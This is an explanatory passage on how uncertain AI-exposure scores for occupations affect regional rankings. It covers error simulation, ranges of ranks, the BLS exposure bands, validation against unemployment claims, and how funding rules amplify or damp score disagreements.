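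Large differences between countries in the work people do help explain this result. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, so any set of scores that rates office work above farm work will put these three in the same order. Even with a rank correlation of 0.993 among 141 countries, a typical shift of about five places is possible. A shift of that size hardly affects a comparison between Burundi (0.14) and Luxembourg (0.37), but it could reorder Norway, Austria, Australia, Belgium and the United States, which all score between 0.320 and 0.323. Regions within a country usually resemble each other more than Burundi resembles Luxembourg, so the stable country ranking is weak evidence that a county ranking would be stable too.

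### Simulating the errors

Recomputing shows whether the order can change, and a simulation estimates how likely the published order is to be right:

1. Draw a new score for each occupation from a distribution around the published one, and use it in both counties.
2. Draw new employment shares for each county, within the sampling error of the employment survey.
3. Recalculate both exposure figures and note which county is ahead.
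4. Repeat this several thousand times.

If the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the survey reached 1,000 workers in each county, Z ranks higher in about 65% of runs, compared with 50% by chance.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the errors in step 1. If an analyst used only the error in O*NET's ratings, Z would lead in 82% of runs, because the simulation would leave out the much larger disagreement over what AI can do. The rating error came to about 0.017 for the bookkeeping clerk's score at the typical precision of a worker survey.

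Both counties also need the same drawn score for each occupation. If the analyst draws the clerks' score separately for each county, the errors no longer cancel, and the uncertainty from the scores comes out more than three times as large as it should be. The opposite mistake is to treat related occupations as independent. A rater who overrates bookkeeping clerks probably overrates payroll clerks too, so a realistic simulation moves the scores of related occupations together.

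### Ranges of ranks

Simulation can produce a range of ranks for each place in a ranking. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical method and free software for this. To find one state's range, the analyst calculates a confidence interval for the difference in exposure between that state and each of the others, making the intervals wide enough that the confidence level applies to all of them together. If six of 50 states are clearly more exposed than that state and 30 are clearly less exposed, its range of ranks is 7th to 20th.

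The width of the range depends on the question. A governor who cares about one state can use the range just described, but a publisher who prints the whole table needs wider ranges, because all 50 have to be right together. For a list of the ten most exposed places, the method gives every place that could belong among the ten, which is usually more than ten places.

These ranges cover only errors that the analyst can estimate statistically. An analyst can also calculate ranges for choices of method, as auditors do each year for the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of 139 economies. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the ranking 5,000 times with different weights, ways of filling in missing data and ways of averaging. For 85 economies, the 90% range covered fewer than ten places.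 For seven it covered more than 20, and for Brunei it covered 33.

A check of an exposure ranking could vary the rater, the importance weights, the credit for tasks that need extra software and the source of employment figures. Stricter data requirements may also narrow the ranges. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places, and the auditors attribute the later improvement to a stricter minimum for the data an economy must have. A publisher of county rankings could likewise leave out counties with too few surveyed workers.

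A narrow range shows only that the alternatives tested give similar results, and the auditors themselves set the limits within which the weights could vary. In an exposure ranking, the alternatives would normally all assume that an occupation has the same content in every region, so the range would not reflect errors in that assumption.

### Asking workers what they do

A survey can test the fixed-content assumption by asking workers with the same occupation code in different places to rate the same tasks. Occupations are chosen differently here than in the second check, because a difference in work content affects the comparison in proportion to the occupation's average share of workers in the two counties. An occupation that is large in both counties therefore matters even if its shares are identical and its national score doesn't affect which county ranks higher.

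Builders are the largest occupation in Y and Z, with an average share of 45%. If builders in Z scored 0.022 lower than those in Y, the gap of 0.01 would disappear. Detecting that difference would require surveying about 600 builders in each county, assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, which would not be worth the cost for a gap of 0.01. If the published gap were 0.05, the builders' scores would have to differ by 0.11 to cancel it, and a survey of about 25 builders in each county could detect that. A survey is therefore most useful for gaps that remain after the cheaper checks.

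### Comparing with an outside outcome

The last check is whether the figures predict something the analyst didn't use to build them. Claude use is a poor test of an index built from Claude use, and official job projections are not fully independent either. BLS explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that its staff used estimates of AI exposure to decide which occupations to research for the projections.

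An exposure measure can correlate strongly with an independent outcome and still add nothing to simpler statistics. In the study by Murugan and colleagues, exposure alone explains 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use per person, on a logarithmic scale. White-collar share and national income together explain 86%, and adding exposure to them leaves that figure unchanged. The results for ChatGPT and for Microsoft's data on AI adoption are much the same. The exposure figures describe real differences between countries, but predicting AI use did not require O*NET or any other task ratings.

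Unemployment claims have the advantage of coming from administrative records. California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes a test using several large layoffs that employers had publicly blamed on AI. Claims rose sharply after these layoffs, especially in highly exposed occupations. The test shows that the tracker can detect a known layoff, but it doesn't measure how often the tracker would raise a false alarm, because it included only layoffs already linked to AI. Many people who lose their jobs never file a claim, and the data can't establish why an employer dismissed anyone.

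Hyman and colleagues found no break in the statewide trend after ChatGPT's release for any exposure group, even with an updated measure of exposure. But UCLA CCPR's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) reports that claims have risen among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations, particularly in the San Francisco Bay Area, without the same increase among similarly educated workers in low-exposure jobs. That fits the Bay Area's high place in exposure rankings, but it would also fit an ordinary slump in technology hiring. A better test would be whether claims rose most in the most exposed of the state's 14 planning regions, after allowing for the industries in each.

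### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' four bands

An agency can publish broad bands instead of a score with a range around it. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used five outside sources to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high AI exposure. Three of the sources measure theoretical exposure: the AIOE of Felten and colleagues, the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and the scores of Eisfeldt and colleagues, who applied much the same rubric as Eloundou and colleagues but with the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two measure observed use: Massenkoff and McCrory's index of Claude use, and an index by Tomlinson and colleagues, who matched conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to work activities.

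The Bureau combined them as follows:

1. It converted each source's scores to percentile ranks, so that 0.8 means that 80% of occupations score lower.
2. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks for each occupation.
3. It took the median of the two observed ranks.
4. It used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, to sort occupations into four bands by these two medians.

The medians and bands make the result more stable than any single score. If the theoretical ranks are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.8, and it would stay there however low the lowest rank was. The observed median is the average of only two numbers, so an outlier still shifts it. Two of the three theoretical sources use nearly the same rubric, and whenever those two agree, the AIOE can't change the median.

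Sorting occupations into bands loses detail. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, 206 occupations are in the top band, about a quarter of the total. They include customer service representatives, whose employment the Bureau expects to fall by 5% by 2035, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow by nearly 4%. An analyst who has only the bands also can't tell which occupations are near a boundary.

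An analyst can apply bands to a region by reporting the share of workers in each one instead of an average. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) does this for industries, classing an industry as highly exposed if it scores more than half a standard deviation above the mean. The share of workers in such industries ranges from 7% in the District of Columbia to 31% in Wyoming. Shares also show how workers are spread across the bands, which an average hides. For example, if clerks are in the high band, nurses in the moderate band and builders in the low band, county Z has more workers than county Y in both the high and low bands.

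Bands absorb small changes in most scores, so they also preserve the order of Y and Z as long as nurses stay in the moderate band. Z then has a larger share of highly exposed workers (40% against 30%) whether nurses score 0.3 or 0.4. But bands magnify small changes that cross a boundary. If the high band starts at 0.35, the second rater's score moves all nurses into it, and the highly exposed share rises to 60% in Y but only 50% in Z, which reverses their order.

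### Errors that all five sources share

Agreement among the five sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on O*NET's descriptions of occupations. The AIOE uses its abilities, the Copilot index uses its work activities, and the other three use its tasks. Suppose bookkeeping clerks spend hours chasing unpaid bills by telephone, but O*NET's task list omits this work. The three task-based sources could not score it, and the other two might miss it too, so all five could agree closely on the wrong band.

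Combining sources reduces only the errors that differ between them. Frank and colleagues' combined index predicted unemployment risk better than single indexes did, but adding a sixth index based on O*NET would not help detect errors that the first five share.

The Bureau states that the bands do not forecast employment, wages, productivity, AI adoption or the replacement of workers, and do not separate automating a task from helping someone do it. The bands are also relative, so a "low" occupation is less exposed than others but may still be affected by AI. The theoretical sources consider AI capabilities only up to mid-2023, which is a serious limitation in late 2026. The sources on observed use infer a person's occupation from the task they ask AI about, so these sources can't show whether clerks themselves use AI.

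California plans to use measures like these mainly for monitoring. In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, California's EDD says it is working to combine them with state employment data to follow labour market changes and help people adapt. The state has also invested nearly $750,000 in an AI workforce strategy for its 45 local workforce boards. Exposure bands suit monitoring reasonably well. In California's tracker, Hyman and colleagues found that narrowing the high-exposure group from the top 25% of claims to the top 10%, 5% or 1% made the spikes sharper but preserved the overall trend.

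### When an agency needs a single number

Dividing money is harder, because each county has to receive a definite sum. An agency can't pay a county somewhere between 7th and 20th place. But it can choose a rule that limits how much an uncertain score matters. Suppose that it divides $1 million between Y and Z, which have equally large workforces:

| Rule | Y's money if nurses score 0.3 | Y's money if nurses score 0.4 |
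|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exposure | $492,000 | $507,000 |
| In proportion to workers in occupations above 0.35 | $429,000 | $545,000 |
| Everything to the more exposed county | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The same disagreement about nurses shifts $15,000 under the first rule, about $117,000 under the second and the whole budget under the third. A single number is therefore fairly safe to use in a proportional formula but dangerous to use as a cut-off. The first rule is safe partly because it splits the budget almost equally between the two counties.

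Cut-offs also affect which workers a programme reaches. With the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of American workers and 34% of the highest-paid fifth are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. With the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use, the shares are 0.5% and 38%. An agency that funds retraining for workers above this cut-off would reach almost none of the lowest-paid fifth if it adopted the second index.

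Sometimes a law requires a cut-off, for example by reserving a fund for the ten most exposed counties. The agency could include every county that might belong among the ten. If there were 16 of them, a fund of $10 million would give each $625,000 instead of $1 million. That is usually better than excluding six counties because of noise in the index, unless a programme needs the full million to work. If the agency must name exactly ten, it can rank counties by their average exposure across the plausible versions of the index. It should choose those versions before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick versions that favour a particular county.
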